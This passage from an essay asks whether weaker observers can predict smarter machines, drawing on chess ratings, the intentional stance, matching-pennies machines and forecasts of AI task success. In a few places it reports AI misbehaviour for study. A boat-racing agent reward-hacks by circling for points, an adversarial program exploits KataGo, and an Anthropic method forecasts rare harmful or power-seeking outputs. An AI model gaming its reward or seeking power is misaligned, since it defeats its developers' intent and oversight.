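so every digit is the opposite of the guess. For example, suppose the observer guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are equally common. It starts by guessing 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now equally common and it guesses 0 again. The resulting sequence is 101010…, on which this observer is wrong every time and a child would soon be right every time. This is again a result of the form $\forall P\,\exists D$. Guessing at random offers no escape, because a program can work out which digit the observer is less likely to guess and print that one, so the observer will be right no more than about half the time.

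Legg's main theorem is that an observer that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so an observer that can learn everything that million-bit programs can produce must be at least about a million bits long. The theorem holds because the observer cannot learn the contrary sequence, and the program for that sequence is barely longer than the observer's own, since it only has to run the observer's program and reverse the guesses. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) conclude more generally, in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data.

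Legg proves that a simple observer can sometimes predict a complex machine. Suppose a machine prints the same random string of a million bits over and over. Its program has to contain the string, so it is about a million bits long. A short program that looks for repetition will predict the machine perfectly once it has enough of the output. An observer must be complex itself only if it has to predict *every* machine up to a certain complexity. The example also shows that a complex machine need not be intelligent, since this one only repeats a random string.

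Legg describes a short program that eventually learns to predict every sequence whose $n$th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. These sequences include the output of any machine without inputs or randomness that prints its digits at a steady pace. After seeing $n$ digits, this simple observer runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, and copies the next digit from the first one that matches the digits so far. After 100 digits this takes up to about $2^{202}$ steps (roughly $6\times 10^{60}$). If the shortest suitable program for the machine is a million bits long, the observer won't try it until it has seen a million digits. A very simple observer can therefore learn to predict any such machine if it has enough time.

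When time is limited, there may be no single ranking of observers from worst to best at prediction. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves that, in general, no predictor with a given time limit can do about as well as every other predictor with a similar limit in every environment. An observer who is worse at prediction overall may therefore predict a particular machine better.

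### Good on speed

In his 1971 note *Free Will and Speed of Computation*, the statistician I. J. Good made the answer depend on how fast the predictor computes.

Suppose a machine takes $N$ steps to reach a decision and runs at $v$ steps per second. An observer simulates it, which takes $c$ steps for each of the machine's steps, and runs at $w$ steps per second. The observer also learns what the decision is about $h$ seconds before the machine does. The forecast comes in time if

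$$\frac{cN}{w}<\frac{N}{v}+h.$$

If the machine takes 10 billion steps at a billion per second, it decides in 10 seconds. An observer with $c=10$ that runs at 2 billion steps per second needs 50 seconds, so its prediction comes too late unless it starts more than 40 seconds before the machine. At 20 billion steps per second, the observer needs 5 seconds and no head start.

So no machine is too fast for every possible observer to predict. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). In his example, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him, which the time hierarchy theorem allows. If free will depended on who could predict whom in practice, a person could lose it when someone else bought a faster computer. *The Free Will Function* (2012) dismisses that approach as too vague and raises the question of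 whether the planets had free will before Kepler wrote down his laws.

A slow observer might also predict a faster machine, given enough time. A reader who commented on Vinge's Principle at Arbital pointed out that people could in theory predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. Someone who examined one position per second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's search, and more than 1,100 years to reproduce a move that took it three minutes.

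A computer a hundred times slower than Deep Blue would need five hours to find the same move. That is too slow to predict moves in a tournament, but fast enough if the players send their moves by post. A person who has never played chess could run the program, wait five hours and know the move days before the letter arrives. The commenter doubted that Deep Blue is more intelligent than someone who can carry out the same steps more slowly. That depends on whether speed counts as intelligence. If it does, this observer is less intelligent than Deep Blue but can still predict its moves.

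### Where skill makes a machine easier to predict

In some domains, a machine becomes more predictable as it gets better. Noughts and crosses can be played in 255,168 ways, according to *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, and ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. If the first player opens in a corner, the only reply that doesn't lose against best play is the centre. A machine that replies at random takes the centre one time in eight, while a perfect machine takes it every time. An observer can predict the perfect machine's reply without understanding the reason for it, by looking it up in the complete map of optimal moves that the webcomic xkcd has published.

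Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the machine. That can't be right for noughts and crosses, where even the most intelligent machine would have to take the centre.

But perfect play doesn't settle every move in tic-tac-toe. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with best play, so predicting the first move requires knowing the machine's habits. Martin Gardner, in a column reprinted as Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, noted that a machine may win more often with reckless moves that set traps than with safe ones that probably lead to a draw. A master would study each opponent's style to predict their likely mistakes. An observer who knows the game's complete solution but not the opponent could therefore still be surprised by the machine's moves.

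Parts of much harder games are also solved. Computers have worked out the result of every legal move in all chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, except those where castling is still possible. When only one move wins, anyone who looks up the position knows what a perfect player will do. A club player is harder to predict, because they may play any of several moves that lose or draw.

The same applies to any question with a single right answer that the observer can look up. A poor calculator asked for $17\times 23$ might give almost any number near 400, but a good one gives 391. A teacher who multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors knows what a successful machine will answer, even if she couldn't have factored the product herself.

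More surprisingly, even an observer who often gets the answer wrong may find a better machine easier to predict. Suppose a test has $m$ options per question. The machine is right with probability $s$, the observer is right with probability $r$, and the observer forecasts that the machine will choose the option that she herself thinks is right. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, her forecast is correct with probability

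$$rs+\frac{(1-r)(1-s)}{m-1}.$$

The observer's chance of predicting the machine's answer increases with the machine's skill $s$ whenever $r>1/m$, that is, whenever she does better than blind guessing. If there are four options and she answers correctly half the time, she correctly predicts a machine that scores 60 per cent about 37 per cent of the time, and a perfect machine 50 per cent of the time.

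A better machine can be harder to predict if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Someone who makes this mistake will correctly predict the answer of a machine that makes it too, but a machine that gets the right answer will surprise her.

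### How much surprise is unavoidable?

A modified version of Yampolskiy's argument gives a minimum for how much the machine must surprise the observer. It uses a set of questions that each have one right answer. The machine answers a fraction $a$ of them correctly. The observer can answer at most a fraction $b$ correctly, using everything available to her in time, including books, computers and copies of the machine. She correctly forecasts a fraction $f$ of the machine's answers.

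Suppose she hands in her forecasts as her own answers. Her forecasts differ from the machine's answers on a fraction $1-f$ of the questions, so she gets at least $a-(1-f)$ right. But she can't get more than $b$ right, so $a-(1-f)\le b$, and therefore

$$1-f\ge a-b.$$

If the machine scores 95 per cent and the observer can score at most 70, she must fail to predict at least 25 per cent of its answers. She could still predict as many as 75 per cent, which is more than she could get right herself, because she may also predict some of the machine's mistakes.

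Whether this surprise is necessary depends on the observer's resources. If she has the answer book, $b$ rises to 1 and the minimum disappears. If she has a copy of the machine and time to run it, $b$ rises to at least $a$, and the minimum also disappears. Unavoidable surprises occur only on questions that the machine answers correctly and she can't answer correctly by any means she has.

The minimum number of surprises can be much smaller in a game. Suppose an observer plays chess by making the moves she predicts a machine would make. If she loses to an opponent that the machine would have beaten in the same game, at least one of her predictions was wrong. The others may all have been right, so a large gap in chess skill may guarantee only one surprise per lost game.

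The inequality doesn't apply to choices that have no right answer. If two delivery routes are equally good, a machine needs no skill to choose between them, and its choice depends on its habits or on chance. If it always takes the first route on its list, a neighbour who has watched it for a week can easily predict its choice, even if it plans the rest of its work far better than he could.

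## What can a less intelligent observer still predict?

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Someone playing against it can't predict most of its moves, but can be almost certain that it will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this example to argue that the smarter a machine is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

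An observer can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that determine it. A passenger who doesn't know which streets a taxi driver will take may still be sure of reaching the station, because nearly all the routes the driver might choose lead there. Similarly, nearly all the games that Stockfish might play against a novice end in a win for Stockfish.

The observer can't work out the result by combining forecasts of the individual moves. RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from the observer's forecasts of Deep Blue's moves, would lose many games that Deep Blue would win. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the observer's expectations about the outcome therefore contain information missing from the move forecasts. In chess, that information usually comes from the program's record.

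### Forecasting a result from ratings

Chess players have ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating $R_A$ who meets a player with rating $R_B$ has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

With an advantage of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. With an advantage of 800 points it is $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so a player could average 0.91 by winning only 82 of 100 games and drawing the other 18.

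Stockfish is rated around 3,600 on computer chess rating lists, and an ordinary club player might be rated 1,500. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the lists are based on games between programs, but the gap is so large that Stockfish would almost certainly win. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could predict this from the ratings alone.

The forecast depends on the difference in skill between the players, not on how good either of them is. If Stockfish plays a copy of itself, the expected score is 0.5, and the observer can't predict which copy will do better. So as machines become smarter, outcomes become easier to predict if the obstacles stay the same. But when a machine competes with equally smart machines, the observer may not be able to predict either its actions or its success.

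Claude Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953) describes a machine that won fairly reliably, though its moves often surprised its designers. Shannon and E. F. Moore had built it to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of pieces. The machine treated the pieces as positive and negative electric charges and moved at a particular point in the resulting field. It won about 70 per cent of its games against people when it went first. The surprising moves looked odd but proved sound when the designers analysed them.

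### Why the observer must know the goal

A forecast that Stockfish will win assumes that Stockfish is trying to win. Suppose someone has reprogrammed it to lose. An observer who doesn't know this still forecasts a score of 0.99 against a player rated 800 points lower, and is wrong in almost every game. Greater skill makes the forecast worse, because a more skilled program that is trying to lose will win by accident less often.

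Even a small doubt about the goal matters. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the program wants to win and a 10 per cent chance that it wants to lose, its expected score is roughly

$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.01=0.892.$$

That is slightly lower than the expected score of a player who is only 400 points ahead but certainly wants to win. More skill cannot raise the forecast above 0.9 while the doubt about whether the player wants to win remains.

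In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They expected it to finish the race quickly, but they had rewarded it for points, which a boat earns by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished, yet the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. An observer who knew that the program was competent would have correctly predicted a high score if they also knew that its goal was points, but would have confidently predicted the wrong outcome if they thought its goal was to finish.

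An observer who doesn't know a machine's goal may still be able to predict some of the means it will use. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, since energy is useful for almost any purpose. For the same reason, we could predict that the machine will go on collecting energy, but not what it will eventually do with that energy.

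### Why the machine must be competent

The observer also needs reason to think that the machine is competent in the particular situation, and a high rating doesn't always provide it. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find its weaknesses, and later versions beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games. The attacking program was otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He slowly surrounded a large ring of KataGo's stones, and the program didn't respond to the threat until it was too late.

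No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker usually beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so each would need a higher rating than the one it beats. A rating treats skill as a single quantity, which works only when a machine has no serious weakness that its opponents can find.

Arbital defines a stricter standard of competence, under which a machine is "efficient" relative to an observer if it never makes a mistake that the observer can predict. An efficient chess program may play a move the observer doesn't understand, but it won't play one that the observer can correctly identify in advance as a blunder. If the observer sees a way to win, the program will find that way or another at least as good. KataGo was not efficient relative to Pelrine, who could predict its mistake and plan to exploit it.

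Efficiency gives the observer a minimum for how well the machine will do, but not a maximum. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who looks at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner and can't tell that it will cool a room, because he doesn't know the physics. He could still predict that a skilled engineer would keep a room at least as cool as he could himself, for example by hanging wet cloths in the window, but he couldn't predict how much cooler the engineer could make it.

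### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a general method, the intentional stance, for predicting a thing's behavior from its goals and beliefs. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs.

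Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An observer taking the physical stance calculates what its circuits will do, and one taking the design stance follows its program. Both methods can give the exact move, but they require detailed knowledge and a lot of calculation. An observer taking the intentional stance looks at the board, works out which move is best, and expects the computer to make it. If the opponent has just taken the computer's queen with an undefended piece that the computer can capture, a beginner can predict the capture.

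Dennett illustrated how much calculation this saves by imagining a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can predict everything by physics. The human overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian could reach the same prediction only by tracing an enormous number of particles. In this example the weaker observer, the human, predicts particular actions as well as an outcome.

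The method becomes less informative when several actions are about equally sensible. The observer can't tell from the phone call which wine the husband will buy. The method also fails to predict a specific action when the observer can't work out what would be sensible. In most positions with Stockfish, the observer can say only that the move will be good.

Predicting a system from its goals and beliefs, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, fails altogether when the system isn't rational in the relevant way. An observer who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and could see the whole board would have expected it to save its stones, but it didn't. In such cases, Dennett advises going back to the design stance and studying how the system works.

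An observer can also apply the method too easily. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone could have predicted that without mentioning beliefs. An observer can also make any behaviour look rational afterwards by choosing suitable goals. Someone who has watched the boat circle in the lagoon can easily say that it wanted points. The stance is useful for prediction only if the observer settles on the goals beforehand and can predict more with them than by assuming that things will continue as they are.

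### The guessing machines of the 1950s

In some games, knowing a player's goal doesn't help predict their moves, but a very simple observer can still predict a clever player. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Neither choice is better in itself, so there is no sensible move to work out, and an observer can only look for habits.

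In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Labs, each used relays (electrically operated switches) to build a machine that played matching pennies by predicting its opponent's choices. *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how they worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had repeated its choice in between. For each situation, it kept a running count from −3 to +3 of whether repeating or switching would have won. If following the count had won the last two times it was in that situation, it did so again. If following the count had won only one of those times, it followed it with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both times, the machine chose at random.

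In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019), a machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people. That is only 53.3 per cent, but it is about six and a half standard deviations above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays. For each of the eight situations, it stored only what its opponent had done the last two times. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted a repeat, and otherwise it guessed. When the two inventors connected their machines through a third that acted as umpire, Shannon's simpler machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten games of 100 rounds and got an average score of 55.8 to 44.2 in its favor.

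Anyone who knew how Shannon's machine worked could in theory beat it. *Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post, quotes a memo in which Shannon said the best possible player would beat it three to one. Suppose a player did the same thing the last two times a certain situation came up. The machine predicts the same action again, so the player does the opposite and is certain to win. The next time the situation comes up, the last two actions differ, so the machine guesses at random. The player repeats the latest action and wins half the time. The last two actions now match again, and the cycle restarts. By alternating between certain wins and even chances, the player wins three quarters of the rounds. Shannon thought this extremely difficult to do mentally, because the player has to keep track of all eight situations.

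In the same memo, Shannon compared his machine to a schoolboy in Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Purloined Letter*, who wins all the marbles in his school by judging how cunning each opponent is. He expects a simpleton who has just shown an even number to switch to odd, and a slightly cleverer boy to stay with even because others will foresee the switch. Tian and colleagues built a program that works similarly. It models each player as reasoning a certain number of steps ahead, and after every round it updates its estimates of how that number changes after wins and losses. With only two choices, the strategies repeat after four levels of reasoning, so the program doesn't need to consider more. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

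### Guessing the next key

Aaronson wrote an even simpler program for a class at Berkeley. Students typed "f" or "d" as randomly as they could, and the program guessed each key before they pressed it. *PHYS771 Lecture 18* reports that such a program can easily get about 70 per cent right, and that this one scored between 70 and 80 per cent when people tried to beat it. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. But one student, who explained that he "just used his free will", held the program to 50 per cent.

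A program of this kind takes the last few keys and counts which keys followed the same sequence earlier. If the student has just typed "fdf", and "d" came next on nine of the twelve earlier occasions, it guesses "d". This method works because people have mistaken ideas about randomness. The writer William Poundstone, interviewed in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), gives the example of five tails in a row, which people find suspicious although it happens on average once in 32 sets of five tosses. People who try to type randomly therefore switch between keys too often.

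Aaronson's figure may be rather high for people in general. In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) collected 32 sequences of 1,000 digits from volunteers who tried to be random, and over a hundred more from people playing against a predictor. The best methods averaged about 64 per cent accuracy. For a handful of people, no method did better than a coin toss, so Aaronson's student was not the only person to be this unpredictable.

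It is less clear whether competition makes people harder to predict. Bocharov and colleagues found little difference between people who played against a predictor and those who just wrote down digits. But *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* found that people playing rock-paper-scissors against a computer could produce choices statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudorandom numbers. Telling them they had to be random to win didn't improve their performance, and they lost the skill when the game ended. The results are not directly comparable, because the first study measured how well programs could guess the next digit and the second measured how far the sequences could be compressed.

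These predictors are much less intelligent than the people they predict, but they are better at keeping accurate counts. The people's intelligence also does little to make them harder to predict, because there is no right answer for them to find. Like the waiter who predicts that a physicist will order tea, the predictors gain none of their subjects' other abilities, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply to them.

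People can also fail to predict a program far simpler than themselves. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), people played rock-paper-scissors against programs that followed fixed patterns. They won between 57.9 and 66.5 per cent of rounds against programs whose next move depended only on the previous moves, compared with the third they would win by chance. Against the most complex program, whose next move also depended on who had won, they did no better than chance.

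### Which tasks will an AI model pass?

Forecasting whether a language model will succeed at a task is like forecasting whether Stockfish will win. In 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to a series of models. They compared each model's success with the time $t$ that skilled people needed for the task. The model's chance of success roughly follows the curve

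$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, $h$ was about 50 minutes. If $\beta$ were 1, such a model would pass 83 per cent of 10-minute tasks and 9 per cent of 500-minute tasks, which is how a chess player would score against someone 400 points stronger.

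Differences in how long tasks take humans accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in AI systems' average success between tasks. Predicting success this way requires only the human working time and a curve, with no ability to write software. But the working time usually comes from an expert who has done the task.

Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues used more information in another 2025 study, which covered 15 models. They had GPT-4o rate some 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or sustained attention a question requires. A standard statistical method then learned from each model's past results how its success depended on these ratings. For strong models such as GPT-4o, it correctly predicted success or failure on about 88 per cent of new questions. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would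 also work well for a strong model. The statistical method can't answer the questions, but it relied on GPT-4o's ratings, so the predictor as a whole was not clearly weaker than the models it predicted.

### Estimating rare outputs

Developers also want to know how often a model will do very rare things, but they can't find out by simple testing alone. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, because $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. A rate just under that would still mean almost three million failures in a billion requests.

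In 2025 Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to predict further ahead. For each test question, they estimated the probability $p$ that the model would give a harmful answer, even when $p$ was far too small for such an answer to appear in a few trials. For a specific harmful text, they could compute $p$ directly from the model's token probabilities. They then measured how the highest $p$ grows with the number of questions. In many cases, each tenfold increase in questions multiplies $-\log p$ for the question with the highest $p$ by about the same factor.

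Suppose that, among 100 test questions, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer does so with probability $10^{-8}$, and that among 1,000 questions the highest probability is $10^{-6}$. The tenfold increase in questions has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the exponent will be −4.5 for 10,000 questions, about −3.4 for 100,000 and about −2.5 for a million. The worst of the million questions would produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts, so a developer who had tested only 1,000 questions would have reason to expect harmful answers after release. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power.

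The extrapolation is a straight line on a graph, which is far simpler than the model. But it uses measurements from the model itself, and it predicts how often something will happen, not what the model will say on any particular occasion. It also assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions, so it can't account for a kind of question that nobody tested.

### People and smaller models as forecasters

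People are not very good at judging what a language model can do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples in which someone saw how a person or a model answered one question and judged how well that person or model would do on another. People expect a model that answers a hard question correctly to get easier ones right, as a person would, but models often don't. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes led people to trust them on too many other questions.

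In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's explanation for its answer to a multiple-choice question and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated how often the model was right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though those answers were no more accurate. In a way, they were using the intentional stance, since a person who explains an answer at length usually knows the subject.

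Language models have an advantage in predicting one another because they tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Suppose a weaker model gets 70 per cent of such questions right, and a stronger one gets those and another 15 per cent right. Both are wrong on the remaining 15 per cent, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, which is 9 per cent of the total. If the weaker model uses its own answers as predictions, it will be right about the stronger one on $70+9=79$ per cent of the questions, more than the 70 per cent it can answer correctly.

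A forecaster can also learn from the other model's record, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. But Sonnet 4 was more capable than several of the models it predicted, so the experiments aren't clear evidence about weaker observers.

The clearest case of a weaker model predicting a stronger one has an everyday use. Large language models are slow because they produce one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, keeps them up to the first mistake and supplies the next token itself. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published the method in 2022. In one test, which involved translating English into German, a model with 77 million parameters guessed for one with 11 billion, about 140 times as many. Its guesses were right about 75 per cent of the time. When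 it guessed seven tokens at a time, each check produced on average

$$\frac{1-0.75^{8}}{1-0.75}\approx 3.6$$

tokens instead of one, and the translation came out 3.4 times as fast.

Many of these tokens are easy to guess, such as the end of a long word. The small model also gets a correction after every mistake, so it never has to predict far ahead.

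## Can a machine be made unpredictable or predictable on purpose?

The guessing machines of the 1950s beat people at matching pennies because people fall into habits. A player can avoid habits by tossing a fair coin for every choice, and a machine can do the same without any intelligence.

### Matching pennies

Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner a penny. A machine shows heads with probability $p$. Its opponent, who wins if the coins match, shows heads with probability $q$. The opponent then wins with probability

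$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

If $p=\tfrac12$, this is one half whatever $q$ is. Even a brilliant opponent who knows exactly how the machine works only breaks even on average, unless she can foresee the toss itself. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a rule that gives each option a probability. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half.

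If the machine shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, her chance of winning is $0.4+0.2q$. She does best by always showing heads, which wins 60 per cent of rounds and earns her an average of 20 pennies per hundred rounds. But she has to notice the bias first. In 100 rounds, 60 heads is only weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin gives 60 or more about once in 35 attempts. In 1,000 rounds, 600 heads is strong evidence, because it is more than six standard deviations above a fair coin's average.

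Showing heads half the time isn't enough to keep a machine safe, because if it strictly alternates between heads and tails, an opponent who spots the pattern wins every round.

Tossing a coin keeps a player from losing on average, but also from winning. Against a person who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a machine that tosses a coin breaks even, while one that counts the person's choices can win 60 per cent of rounds. To win that often, the machine must always make the same choice, which a clever opponent could exploit.

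### Animals and language models as players

Monkeys become less predictable when an opponent exploits their predictability. In *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against a computer. While the computer chose at random, the monkeys favoured one option, which did them no harm. When the computer began to exploit that bias, they chose both options about equally often, but tended to repeat a winning choice and abandon a losing one. When it exploited this habit too, their choices became less patterned.

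In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzees play games in which one player, the matcher, earned food when both players chose the same side. In some games, a match was worth more on one side than on the other. If a match on the left earns three pieces of apple and a match on the right earns one, the other player should choose right 75 per cent of the time, because the matcher then expects the same amount from either side ($3\times 0.25 = 1\times 0.75$). The equilibrium rates for this player in the three games were 50, 75 and 80 per cent, and the chimpanzees' rates were 50, 73 and 79. People also played one of the games, and their rates were on average about 13 percentage points from equilibrium, compared with about 2 for the chimpanzees.

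But the chimpanzees' individual choices were easier to predict from earlier rounds than the people's were, even though their overall rates were nearly perfect. (This comparison left out the quarter of sessions in which a chimpanzee strongly favoured one side.)

Language models in 2025 were poor at randomising, even though software picks their words partly at random. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that they struggle to give answers with the probabilities a user requests. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) found exploitable patterns in how a model played rock-paper-scissors. When prompted to write a random string and derive its move from it, the model kept an average score near zero against programs designed to exploit such patterns.

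*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt, while stronger ones could randomise more, especially when the prompt stated that choosing evenly was the equilibrium. So recognising that a game calls for randomness takes some ability. A model doesn't need that ability to play randomly, since a programmer could connect even the weakest of these models to a random-number generator and instruct it to play whatever comes out.

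### A generator with a secret key

A machine that tosses a coin can't foresee its own choices either. A pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that computes random-looking numbers from a seed, removes this drawback if its seed, called the key, stays secret. One common design combines the key $k$ with a counter, using a function $F$ that scrambles them thoroughly:

$$x_i=F_k(i),\qquad i=1,2,3,\ldots$$

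If each $x_i$ is a single bit, the machine can show heads when it is 1 and tails when it is 0.

Cryptographers call such a generator secure if no efficient program that sees the first $n$ bits can guess the next one with a probability noticeably above one half. More precisely, any efficient program's advantage over one half must shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/m$ as the key length $m$ grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator with this property also passes every other efficient test of randomness.

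The owner, who has the key, can compute the next choice immediately. With the counter design she can also compute the millionth choice without computing the earlier ones. A machine with access to its own key can do the same, so it is predictable to itself and unpredictable to observers without the key. This is the reverse of Lloyd's case, in which a decider can't foresee all its own decisions.

An observer could try all the keys. There are $2^{128}$ keys of 128 bits, or about $3.4\times 10^{38}$, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An observer with unlimited computing power could easily find the key from a few hundred bits of output, because almost certainly only one key would fit them. The simple observer in Legg's paper, which runs every program in turn, would also eventually learn to predict the generator. The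 generator is therefore unpredictable only to observers with limited computing power.

A pseudorandom generator is unpredictable only if there is no fast way to predict its output without knowing its seed, and nobody has proved that for any generator. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby published a proof that secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. Proving it would also show that P differs from NP, and so settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

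A good generator is useless if others can guess the key. In 1995 two students at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found that the Netscape web browser derived its secret numbers from the time of day and two numbers that identified running programs. This left so few possibilities that an attacker could find the right one with an ordinary computer.

### Easy to write, hard to predict

Some texts are much harder to predict than to write. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a list on the internet in which each entry is the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer might choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". Anyone predicting the second number from the first has to factor 8633.

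That takes a minute or two by hand. If each prime has 300 digits, the writer's computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let the reader's computer factor the product in a reasonable time. As with time-lock puzzles, only someone who started from the primes has the shortcut. The order also matters, because a reader who sees the primes first can predict the product by multiplying them.

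Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. He also claims that predicting human text is harder than being a human. A commenter disputed that but accepted that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. The example supports only this weaker claim, but that is enough to show that a simple program can write text that readers far more capable than the program can't predict.

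The general reason is that predicting a writer is at least as hard as imitating one, and can be harder. Someone who knows the right probability of every next word can imitate the writer by drawing words with those probabilities. But anyone can write a convincing list of products and primes by choosing their own primes, without being able to predict a single entry in someone else's list. *The Ammann Hypothesis* makes a similar point, that a fox needs a larger brain than a hare to predict which way the hare will run. If the hare could toss a fair coin at every turn, however, no brain would be large enough to predict its path.

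### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Players can also be unpredictable to each other without anyone intending it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved this for certain games in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They count a forecast as good if it gets the opponent's probabilities approximately right, so a player doesn't have to foresee the result of a coin toss. In matching pennies for a dollar, two rational players who care only about money can make good forecasts, because each can work out that the other will show heads half the time.

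Foster and Young then replace the dollar with treats. If both players show heads, Bella buys Adam an ice cream, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If only Adam shows heads, he buys Bella a cola, and if only Bella does, he buys her crisps. They play every day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat. The following argument applies if both care only about the current day.

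1. Suppose Adam forecasts that Bella will show tails. He wants to match, so he shows tails for certain. If Bella forecasts well, she expects this and shows heads, which makes Adam's forecast wrong. The same happens with any other pair of forecasts that leads both to a definite choice.
2. So both can forecast well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
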